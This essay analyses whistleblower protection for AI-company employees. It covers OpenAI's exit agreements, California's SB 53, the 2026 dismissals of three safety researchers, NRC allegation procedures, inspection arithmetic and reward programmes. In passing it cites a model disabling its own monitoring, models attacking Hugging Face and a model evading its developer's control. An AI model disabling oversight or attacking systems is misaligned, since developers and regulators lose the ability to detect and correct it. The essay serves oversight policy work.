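In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares. William Saunders, another former employee, later told a Senate committee that people who did not sign stood to lose all their shares in the company. He said those who did sign had to promise not to tell anyone about it, so an outsider could not know whether a former employee was silent because of an agreement.

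The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. The company then released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that it also created a hotline for raising concerns anonymously.

In July 2024, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to government rewards. These terms would have deterred reports to the officials responsible for investigating them, while the non-disparagement terms mainly deterred public criticism. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and pointed to the changes it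 had already made.

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The SEC does not have to show that an agreement silenced anyone. In its first such case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality form that threatened staff with discipline, although the agency knew of no one the form had stopped from reporting. But the rule applies only to securities matters, so an agreement that discouraged an engineer from telling California about a dangerous model might not break it.

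SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. Under the federal bill, no contract can waive an employee's rights. That would make such a waiver unenforceable in court, but many people would obey one without consulting a lawyer. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose copying the SEC's approach and making it illegal even to include a term that staff could reasonably read as forbidding a report.

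None of these measures would fully protect someone who goes to the press. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned on social media that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill covers that kind of report. The EU Directive protects public disclosure if official channels have failed to act in time, the danger to the public is imminent, or a report to the authorities would probably bring retaliation or achieve nothing.

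### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three safety researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company as saying its investigation had confirmed violations of its policies. A week later the researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, published a letter they had sent to the company's safety leadership.

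NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the accounts of Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing OpenAI's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the technical staff to remove that access.

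OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter and remained committed to outside evaluation. METR declined to comment.

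Under current law, Korbak's conversations with METR were probably not protected disclosures. METR is a private non-profit, and neither SB 53 nor California's general law lists outside evaluators among the people an employee may report to. Nor does the federal bill, which protects people who assist an investigation by a regulator, law enforcement or Congress, but METR was investigating at OpenAI's invitation. Protecting evaluators' own staff, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would not cover Korbak, who worked for the developer. A law would have to add evaluators to the list of permitted recipients.

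The researchers could have a stronger claim if they had raised the same concerns with their managers. California law protects an employee who tells a superior about a suspected violation of law, and SB 53 protects safety staff who warn a superior about a catastrophic risk. The researchers have said publicly that they were outspoken about safety, but a court would need to know what each of them said and to whom. A general argument that the industry should slow down would probably not qualify, but a warning that OpenAI was about to publish a false statement about a catastrophic risk probably would. Giving evidence to California's attorney general, who was investigating the attack at the time, would probably qualify too.

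If a researcher could show that they had made a protected disclosure, most of the remaining steps would be easier. Dismissal is clearly an adverse action, and managers would have known about concerns raised with them directly. Gitau and colleagues point out that California presumes retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a protected activity. METR's entire investigation of the attack took place in the 90 days before the dismissals, so a report that a researcher made to a manager during the investigation would fall within the time limit. The employer can rebut the presumption.

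OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court would look for a written policy, records of each violation and proof that the company had fired others for similar conduct. If OpenAI gave no written reasons, as Korbak says, its case would be harder to prove, but that wouldn't show its reasons were false. Wang's case might depend on why she opened the inbox and how OpenAI had treated other employees who kept access they no longer needed.

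An employee whose job is to help outside investigators constantly has to decide what to tell them. A developer could make these decisions less risky by agreeing in writing beforehand what its staff may share, and by promising not to dismiss anyone for an honest mistake.

### Whether protection works

Few whistleblowers win before American officials. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary of a listed company rather than the company itself. Congress changed the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) found that in the law's first three years, employees won 3.6% of the cases decided at the first stage and 6.5% of those decided by a judge on appeal. Moberly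 blamed this partly on officials who read the law too narrowly and misapplied its burden of proof.

These figures do not show how many of the losing claims deserved to win. Some people may have lost because their employers had good reasons to dismiss them. Strong cases are also more likely to settle, and settlements do not count as wins. The cases that failed because of who employed the worker are still relevant to AI, since SB 53 excludes contractors and many employees in the same way.

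Since 1999, UK law has protected people who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not it involves a crime. But to win a claim of unfair dismissal, a whistleblower generally has to convince an employment tribunal that the report was the main reason for the dismissal. University of Greenwich research on judgments from 2015 to 2018 found that claimants lost most of the cases that tribunals decided. Covering more kinds of danger is therefore not enough if whistleblowers still struggle to prove why they were dismissed.

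A law could still make work safer even if few people win under it, because employers may treat staff more carefully to avoid being sued. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) tested this in American states, which adopted such protection at different times. It compared changes in workplace injuries between states with and without the protection, and found that injuries fell where workers gained it. This is better evidence than a count of court victories because it measures safety directly, though states that adopted protection may also have changed in other ways that the comparison did not account for.

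The result may not fully apply to AI or pathogen research. A factory worker who reports an unguarded machine is often the person it would injure, and the repair is usually obvious. An AI engineer may be reporting a danger to strangers that colleagues think is unlikely and that nobody knows how to remove. Protection would make it safer for the engineer to report the danger, but would give the company less reason to agree with the report. There is no comparable study of AI companies, where the first such protections date only from January 2026.

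### Leaks and bad-faith reports

Employers worry that broad protection would let staff reveal trade secrets or invent accusations. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would greatly increase the number who might use the law unfairly against companies. His group wanted to protect the public while taking companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously.

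Leaks are a greater worry when an employee goes to the press than when the employee reports to authorities or managers, and SB 53 and the federal bill protect the latter kind of report. Federal trade secret law already protects a person who discloses a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That protection might not cover warnings about a danger that breaks no law, so a legislature that wanted to protect those warnings would need to extend it. The legislature could also require the official who receives the report to keep the technical details confidential.

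Existing tests exclude many bad-faith reports. An employee who knows that an accusation is false cannot reasonably believe it, and the EU Directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information. The federal bill protects only lawful acts, so an employee could not use it to excuse copying and selling a model's weights. A company can also dismiss a whistleblower for misconduct if it can prove that it would have done so without the report.

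These safeguards will not prevent every abuse. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a plausible safety complaint first, and the company would then have to meet a demanding standard of proof to dismiss him. A 90-day presumption of retaliation makes that tactic more attractive. The company's best defence is careful records of performance and discipline, which an honest company can keep at modest cost. A researcher who stays silent because her contract or job title might leave her unprotected has no similar way to reduce her risk.

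## Where a report goes and who acts on it

A worker who decides to report a danger still has to choose whom to tell. Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer discovers that a model switched off its own monitoring during routine internal work, and that the company has publicly stated that this has never happened. Her manager could correct the statement the same day. A regulator might need months to establish the facts but could seek a penalty. A journalist could tell the public but could not make the company do anything.

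### Managers, internal channels and the board

In its brochure for nuclear workers, the NRC (2017) encourages them to report concerns to their own management first, because the company running a plant is best able to keep it safe. They may go directly to the NRC at any time. A manager at an AI company can likewise read the test records, question the people involved and stop the work. But the manager will know who complained, and may have written the false statement being reported.

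SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have an internal process through which staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents can anonymously report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and its response. It must also give its officers and directors, except any implicated in a report, a quarterly summary of the reports and its responses.

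The monthly updates help the engineer decide whether to go further. If the company is still "reviewing" her report after three months, she has good reason to take it to the state.

The Institute for Law & AI finds several weaknesses in this process. The law requires the channel to be "reasonable" but doesn't specify who should run it, so a company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. Nothing explicitly forbids the company from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report. An employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she has legal protection only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. Someone who honestly reports a weak suspicion could therefore lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes her.

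Directors can order an independent investigation, delay a release or replace the chief executive. Under SB 53, however, they may first hear of a concern three months after an employee raised it, in a summary that the company's own staff prepared. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend that the board oversee the reporting channel, independently of executives and company lawyers, and that staff be able to use it to contact directors themselves.

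Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is campaigning for AI companies to publish their internal reporting policies. Readers can already partly compare the companies through their safety frameworks, which show whether anyone independent of the product teams would examine a concern. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, the staff who check whether a company follows its own rules. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive dedicated to risk, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 25% each, and the median score was zero.

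These scores measure written commitments, so a company may have better arrangements than its framework describes. But Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks leave unclear who makes the final decision on major steps such as pausing development, so an employee reading one might not learn who has the power to act on her warning.

### Officials in California and Brussels

California's attorney general can receive reports of both lawbreaking and catastrophic risk. His office runs a whistleblower hotline and refers calls to the appropriate authority. He could act on the engineer's evidence, because SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and he can sue over them. If the company had told the truth and she only thought its safeguards were too weak, he would have no clear mandate to intervene, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

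She could also report the false statement to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports. But that office has no clear power to make a company change its conduct, and SB 53 would not protect her if she warned it about a danger that involved no violation of the law. The state must withhold employees' reports from public records requests, but the institute notes that neither office has to offer an anonymous or confidential channel.

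The European Union's AI Office launched an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. Mainoo and Mukhi (2026), in *Whistleblowing in Focus*, explain that people can use it to report suspected violations of the AI Act anonymously to the AI Office, without going through a national authority. The tool opened more than eight months before the EU's whistleblower directive began to cover reports about the AI Act, so early users had to rely mainly on anonymity for protection.

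The AI Office is better placed than California's officials to check what an insider tells it, because it can compare the account with the safety frameworks and risk reports that developers send it. The EU directive gives those who receive a report seven days to acknowledge it and three months to give the whistleblower substantive feedback. Ganz and Koch consider such deadlines essential, because the belief that nothing will happen is the main reason people stay silent.

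That belief appears to be common in AI companies. Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* cites an AI Whistleblower Initiative survey of employees at leading AI developers. Every respondent was "not very" or "not at all" confident that the government would understand a concern and act on it.

The result is hard to interpret because Ganz and Koch do not say how many people responded or how the organisation found them. If the organisation had questioned ten employees chosen at random and all ten lacked confidence, as many as a quarter of all employees could still have been confident. With 100 respondents, that upper limit would be about 3%. The respondents may also have been atypical, since people who distrust the authorities may be more willing to answer a whistleblower group's survey. The article appeared around the time the EU opened its tool, so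 the survey cannot show whether the new channels have changed employees' views.

Ganz and Koch attribute the distrust to a lack of expertise in government. An official who hears that a model has evaded its developer's control has to understand the claim, test it and decide what to do. California's attorney general had announced that he was hiring an AI expert, which would help, but one specialist could not investigate several companies at once.

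### Legislators, advisers and journalists

A legislative committee can question executives in public, and legislators can close gaps in the law. They can also pressure a company without passing a law. In August 2024, for example, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI with concerns that its non-disclosure agreements could discourage whistleblowers. But legislators have no routine way to inspect a laboratory, and a new law may take years.

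Legal protection for reporting to legislators is also uncertain. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that this includes members of Congress. California's general law protects an employee who reports a violation of law to a public body that is holding a hearing or inquiry. This would cover reports to a state legislative committee investigating AI companies.

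An advice organisation has no power over a laboratory, but it can help an employee before she commits to making a report. Through the AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service, she can anonymously put a question to independent experts whom she helps to choose. The question must not reveal confidential information, so the engineer might ask how serious it is when a model disables its monitoring, without naming the model or the company. The Initiative also puts people in touch with lawyers, some of whom work for free, and offers grants towards legal costs.

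Journalists can compare several insiders' accounts and bring a problem to the attention of customers, investors and officials at once. They can't demand a company's records, and they may not be able to judge technical evidence without outside help. The law seldom protects employees who go to the press, so many will consider doing so only after other routes have failed.

### The nuclear regulator's allegation programme

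The NRC has a far more developed system for handling reports, which it calls allegations. Its *Management of Allegations* (2024) sets out the procedure. An NRC employee who receives a concern should pass it to a coordinator within five days. If the concern suggests an urgent danger, managers can act at once. Otherwise, a board of at least three officials normally meets within 30 days to judge how serious the concern is and assign the work. The board can order an inspection, ask the company for an explanation or refer suspected deliberate violations to the agency's investigators.

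Within the same 30 days, the NRC normally sends anyone who gave their name a letter restating the concern, so they can correct any misunderstanding. If the case takes a long time, the NRC sends an update about every 180 days. At the end, it sends its findings on each point, though with less detail about security problems.

The NRC prefers to ask the company for information, because the company has ready access to the equipment, records and staff. It generally avoids this if the request would reveal who complained, or if the complaint is about the senior managers who would receive it. The company has to explain how it kept its review independent and chose whom to interview, and NRC staff should verify part of the answer themselves.

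The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to this practice in a letter to the agency. POGO argued that a company has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own management's failures, and that people who go to the regulator have often already raised the problem with the company or fear retaliation. The NRC can also compel witnesses to testify, which a company cannot. The rules on independence and verification partly address the objection, but the company still collects much of the evidence.

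Inspectors protect people who report a problem by writing it up without mentioning that anyone complained. The inspectors usually do not know the source's name, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*. The NRC warns people that it may have to identify them to a court, to Congress or in an emergency. When someone complains of retaliation, the NRC always gives the employer that person's name, because it could not investigate otherwise.

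The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 lists 261 allegations, 3% fewer than in 2023. Some came from companies, members of the public or the agency's own staff rather than workers. From 2020 to 2024 the NRC confirmed an average of about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of nuclear material, such as fuel plants and hospitals. In 2024 the shares were 18% and 39%, with some cases still open. Unconfirmed concerns were not necessarily false, because the NRC may close a case when it has too little information or when the facts are true but reveal no safety problem or violation.

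By the end of April 2025, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had not confirmed any of the retaliation complaints it received in 2024, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Its investigators, who also handle deliberate safety violations, opened 90 cases and closed 98 in the year to September 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026).

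The Saint Lucie plant in Florida shows what the programme can uncover. Allegations from people working there rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024, when the median for an operating reactor site was 3. Ten of the concerns were that staff felt discouraged from raising safety problems. The NRC interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to report nuclear safety concerns up the chain of command. Staff in other departments said they felt free to speak, but most of the 12 interviewed were reluctant to use the company's internal programme for raising concerns.

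Inspectors returned in December 2024 and March 2025, and on the second visit they found no new problems with the plant's safety culture. NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* shows that allegations about the plant from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to 3 in 2025, with 2 more in the first half of 2026. Staff may have regained trust in their managers or lost interest in reporting. The March interviews make the first explanation more likely.

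At the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, allegations from people on site rose from 3 to 11 in the same year. The NRC spoke to 179 people there and found them comfortable raising concerns, so a similar rise in allegations was not a sign of the same problem.

### How an inspection can expose the person who reported

The NRC publishes the number of allegations for each reactor site but not for most smaller workplaces, where an employer could more easily guess who had complained. The same problem arises in an AI company if only three engineers could have seen a test record. Leaving the whistleblower's name off the report does little to protect them, and the regulator's response may reveal that one of the three spoke.

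*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models whistleblowing as a game between an authority, a person who may be misbehaving and a potential whistleblower who sees what that person does. In a laboratory, these could be a regulator, a manager and an engineer. The manager cannot see a confidential report but can see an inspection, and threatens to punish the engineer if the regulator inspects. If the regulator inspects only after a report, every inspection shows that someone reported. The threat alone then keeps the engineer silent, so a regulator that responds too readily to reports can end up receiving none.

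One remedy is to inspect even when nobody has reported anything, so that an inspection reveals less. *Illustration, with invented figures.* Suppose that someone reports a problem in 10% of periods and that a report triggers an inspection 60% of the time. In periods without a report, the regulator still inspects 5% of the time. Inspections after a report then occur in 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% of periods, and unprompted ones in 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%. When inspectors arrive, the chance that someone reported is

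0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.045) ≈ 57%.

If the regulator raises the rate of unprompted inspections to 30%, they occur in 27% of periods and the chance drops to

0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.27) ≈ 18%.

If three engineers are equally likely to have made the report, the manager's suspicion of each falls from 19% to 6%. A manager who punished all three after every inspection would usually punish people who had reported nothing, and would lose skilled staff for no benefit.

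The regulator can also protect people by not inspecting in response to some reports. The 60% figure is based on that assumption, and the table shows what happens if the regulator investigates every report instead.

| Reports that trigger an inspection | Chance of inspection without a report | Inspections per 100 periods | Chance that someone reported, given an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 10.5 | 57% |
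| 100% | 5% | 14.5 | 69% |
| 60% | 30% | 33 | 18% |
| 100% | 30% | 37 | 27% |

A regulator that often makes unprompted inspections can follow up every report and still expose whistleblowers less than one that rarely makes such inspections and ignores 40% of reports. This matters most for catastrophic risks, where ignoring even one accurate warning could be disastrous.

The drawback of more unprompted inspections is that the regulator needs more inspectors and the laboratories' staff have to spend more time answering questions. Suppose the regulator oversees ten laboratories, each period is a month, and 60% of reports trigger an inspection. Raising the unprompted rate from 5% to 30% increases the number of inspections from about 13 a year to about 40. If each takes four inspectors two weeks, the additional 27 require about five more full-time inspectors. Some of this extra work would be worth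 doing anyway, because unprompted inspections can find problems that nobody has reported.

Inspectors work at nuclear plants every day, so a question about a pump attracts little attention even if a worker's report prompted it. SB 53 does not set up routine inspections of AI laboratories, so an unexpected request from the attorney general for a particular test record would suggest that someone had reported it. An outside auditor who regularly asked for a random selection of records could include the suspicious record without drawing attention to it.

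*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a way to protect workers who report harassment, using telephone surveys for a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. VoxDev, a website about research on developing economies, reports that the researchers asked 2,245 workers whether their supervisors had threatened or harassed them. For a randomly chosen group of workers, the survey system automatically recorded some answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. Anyone whose answer appeared as a complaint could then plausibly blame the system.

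The researchers could still estimate the true rate because they knew how many complaints the system had added. In an invented example, if the system turns 20% of answers into complaints and 24% of the records end up as complaints, then 5% of the workers must actually have complained, since 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24. Under direct questioning, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment and 1.8% reported sexual harassment. When the system added complaints, the estimates were almost four times as high. Reports of threats, already more common at 9.9%, rose by 45%.

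Boudreau and colleagues also found that removing information about which team a worker belonged to did not significantly increase reporting, and it left the company unable to see which teams had a problem. Plausible deniability worked better than this form of anonymity.

A laboratory could use such a survey to learn how many of its staff believe managers are hiding bad test results, but not to collect technical warnings, because random false alarms about particular models would waste investigators' time and a real warning needs details. An engineer who found that a model had switched off its monitoring, for example, would have to say when it happened and what the records showed. If only three people had access to those records, her description could identify her almost as surely as her name would.

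## Paying people who report wrongdoing

An engineer who reports a danger, even through the best possible channel, gains nothing and may lose her job. A *reward programme* pays whistleblowers a share of any penalty their reports lead to. The United States runs the largest programmes, which cover securities fraud, fraud against the government and vehicle safety. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill on AI whistleblowers offers rewards.

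### From tip to payment

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the reward programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how it works. A person must volunteer original information before the agency asks about the subject. If the information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC must pay the person 10% to 30% of the money it collects. The SEC posts a notice of each case with sanctions that large, and people who think their tips helped can apply for an award. Awards come from a fund of money paid by violators.

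The SEC presumes that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if that is $5 million or less and nothing counts against them. Otherwise it considers how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped investigators. It may pay more to people who also used their company's internal reporting channel, and less to those who waited too long or took part in the wrongdoing. In the year to September 2025, it cut eight awards for delay and four for participation.

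The SEC's yearly whistleblower awards vary widely. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) lists more than $255 million for 47 people, two of whom shared about $98 million. In fiscal 2025 the agency awarded just over $60 million to 48 people. Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026) gives the latest figures as 65 awards worth more than $158 million. The programme has awarded more than $2.4 billion since it began.

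Whistleblowers cannot count on being paid. In fiscal 2025 the SEC refused awards to 275 people, and only about 15% of the claimants it ruled on succeeded, though some of those refused had probably contributed nothing. According to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, the agency rejected all 24 claims it decided in the next three months. One successful claimant in 2025 received no money because the SEC had not collected any from the violator.

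Awards also depend on how hard the agency pursues companies. In fiscal 2026 the SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion. Even if it collected all of that and every case came from a whistleblower's tip, it could pay at most about $330 million in awards.

### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act lets a whistleblower who knows that a company has cheated the federal government sue on the government's behalf, in a case called a *qui tam* suit. The Justice Department can take over the case, or the whistleblower can pursue it alone. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers.

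The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* attributes more than $5.3 billion of the record $6.8 billion total to whistleblowers' suits. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits that year, also a record. Settlements and judgments since 1986 exceed $85 billion, but the government has not received all of it. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) notes that the 2025 total includes a $1.6 billion judgment against the drug company Janssen that is under appeal.

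These suits face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that whistleblowers who sue on the government's behalf act as its officers without being properly appointed. An appeals court rejected that reasoning on 1 September 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains. The court sent the case back for the judge to consider whether the suits give private people powers that belong to the president. Holland & Knight (2026) expected whistleblowers to keep suing in the meantime. A reward programme for AI could avoid this dispute by following the SEC's model, in which the agency brings the case.

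### The Hyundai and Kia award

The vehicle-safety programme is the closest of the three to AI safety, because it rewards reports of physical danger. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, reported the company's safety lapses to American regulators in 2016, according to Claims Journal's *Auto Safety Regulator Awards Over $24M to Hyundai Motor Whistleblower* (2021). In November 2020 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and had given the agency inaccurate information about serious engine defects. The two companies agreed to penalties of $210 million. NHTSA paid Kim the maximum award in 2021, five years after his report.

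The law let NHTSA pay up to 30% of the money the government collected. Only $81 million of the penalties reached it in cash, so the award was

0.30 × $81 million ≈ $24.3 million,

or about 12% of the announced penalties. An AI regulator might prefer a settlement in which the company spends money on better safeguards instead of paying a fine. Under a rule like NHTSA's, that could leave the whistleblower with nothing.

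Congress created the vehicle programme in 2015, but NHTSA did not publish final rules for it until December 2024. Covington's *NHTSA Publishes Whistleblower Program Final Rule* (2024) explains that contractors, like current and former employees, can qualify.

### Do rewards expose more fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined every reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to see who had exposed it. They found that the obvious candidates, such as investors, auditors and the SEC, could not be relied on to expose fraud. In an early version of the study, they credited employees with 19% of the cases, industry regulators with 16% and the media with 14%.

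The SEC programme did not yet exist, but employees could already win rewards for exposing fraud against the government. The prospect of money made people more likely to report such fraud, and Dyck and colleagues found no increase in frivolous suits. Their sample contains only exposed frauds, so it cannot show how many employees knew of a fraud and stayed silent despite the reward.

A later study, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), came closer to isolating the effect of money by using appeals-court decisions that made False Claims Act suits more rewarding for whistleblowers. The sample included more than 5,000 suits, according to *Do Cash-for-Whistleblower Programs Really Work?*, a summary by the law firm Waters Kraus. When the incentives rose, whistleblowers filed more suits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share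 ended in settlement. If money had mainly attracted worthless claims, both shares should have fallen.

Investigations also grew longer, which raises the cost of the programme. Officials may have had more promising evidence to follow, or the additional suits may have been harder to resolve.

The worry about weak claims has some basis. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only 30% of suits ended in settlement and only half of the whistleblowers had told their company first. But whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at badly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate complaints and more likely to retaliate. Some whistleblowers therefore had good reason to go straight to the government.

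Rewards could do more good by preventing fraud than by exposing it, but prevention is harder to measure because a successful programme also exposes more of the remaining fraud. Heemin Lee's research on state versions of the False Claims Act, described by Chicago Booth, found that the threat of whistleblowing reduced a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%. The SEC programme had a similar effect, and a 2022 study by Philip Berger and Lee again found that it deterred accounting fraud.

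Jaron Wilde's 2017 study, sometimes cited for the same point, instead found that companies misreported their finances less after an employee had made a whistleblowing complaint against them. This suggests that being reported makes a company more careful, whether or not anyone is paid for the report.

*Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, a survey of the research by Spagnolo and Nyreröd, calls the evidence on rewards "rather encouraging". Nearly all of that evidence concerns fraud, where investigators can trace payments and a court can put a figure on the loss. An official who receives a warning about an AI model may have neither payments to trace nor a measurable loss, which makes it harder to tell good reports from bad ones.

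### True reports, false reports and motives

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) draws on a 2016 economic model by Yehonatan Givati. In that model, the best size for a reward increases with how much a company expects to gain by breaking the law and how much the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting it. Both are high in AI. A developer may gain a lead over its competitors by skipping a safety step, and the engineer who reports it may give up an exceptionally well-paid career in a small industry where people know one another.

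A larger reward also tempts people to make false reports. These weaken the law if officials often believe them, because a company that expects to be punished anyway has less reason to behave. What deters the company is

(chance of a penalty if it breaks the law − chance of a penalty if it obeys) × size of the penalty.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the penalty is $10 million. Without rewards, a company that breaks the law has a 40% chance of being penalised, and one that obeys has a 5% chance because of mistaken or malicious reports. Breaking the law then adds 0.35 × $10 million = $3.5 million to the company's expected penalties. Rewards bring in more reports, both true and false. If the chances rise to 60% and 10%, this amount grows to $5 million. If officials are easily fooled and the chances rise to 60% and 35%, it falls to $2.5 million, and the company has less reason to obey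 than it had without rewards.

The number of false reports matters less than how many of them succeed. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, some 12,000 of them from two people, and it could reject worthless ones without penalising anybody. But staff still have to read every tip, and Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC's office has only 30 to 50 people for this work. They argue that an AI office would need better funding. If that office missed true reports among the false ones, people would stop sending true ones.

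The reward also has to be smaller than the penalty. If a $1 million penalty brought a $1.5 million reward, a manager could break the law, have a colleague report it, and split the $500,000 profit with the colleague.

How well rewards work depends on why people report. Beri and Baker cite a 2009 paper by Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur, which showed that the best policy varies with whistleblowers' motives. Someone who wants to clear her conscience may report even if she expects officials to do nothing. Someone who wants to prevent harm will report only if she thinks they will act, so hiring competent investigators may do more to persuade her than raising the reward. Someone with a grudge may need no reward at all, and officials should check their evidence with particular care.

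Payment could discourage people who report out of duty, if they fear looking greedy. Beri and Baker say that experiments on this question conflict. They found moral motives in most of their own cases, but still conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks.

### What an AI engineer would stand to gain

Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. No AI law pays whistleblowers the SEC's percentages. The table shows what a whistleblower with that much at stake could receive if one did.

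| Penalty | Amount | 10% award | 30% award |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, maximum for one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| New York or Illinois, maximum for a repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Hyundai and Kia, cash collected | $81 million | $8.1 million | $24.3 million |
| EU, 3% of turnover for a company with $10 billion in revenue | $300 million | $30 million | $90 million |

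SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, so a 30% award would be at most $300,000, or 15% of the $2 million in shares that Kokotajlo risked. A programme that copied the SEC's rules exactly would pay nothing for a single violation, because the SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million. To match the value of his shares, the state would have to collect about $6.7 million if it awarded 30%, or $20 million if it awarded 10%.

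The comparison is not quite fair because neither the loss nor the reward is certain. Suppose an engineer thinks she has a 20% chance of receiving the full $300,000, for an average reward of $60,000. If retaliation would cost her $2 million, the reward makes up for the risk only if the chance of retaliation is below 3%. Most people who have watched colleagues get dismissed would estimate a higher chance.

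Awards that satisfy whistleblowers in other industries may also be too small for employees at AI labs. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* (Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos) estimates that whistleblowers under the False Claims Act can expect about $140,000, which is roughly three months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer, according to self-reported data.

Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of penalties than the SEC does, unless the penalties are high enough to make up for a smaller share. In California, a larger share would not be enough without higher penalties, because even the whole of a $1 million penalty would cover only half of a whistleblower's $2 million loss.

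### Rewards for reporting a danger that breaks no law

A whistleblower who is paid a share of the penalty gets nothing if there is no penalty. For example, if an engineer's warning had stopped OpenAI's models from attacking Hugging Face, there would have been no fine to share.

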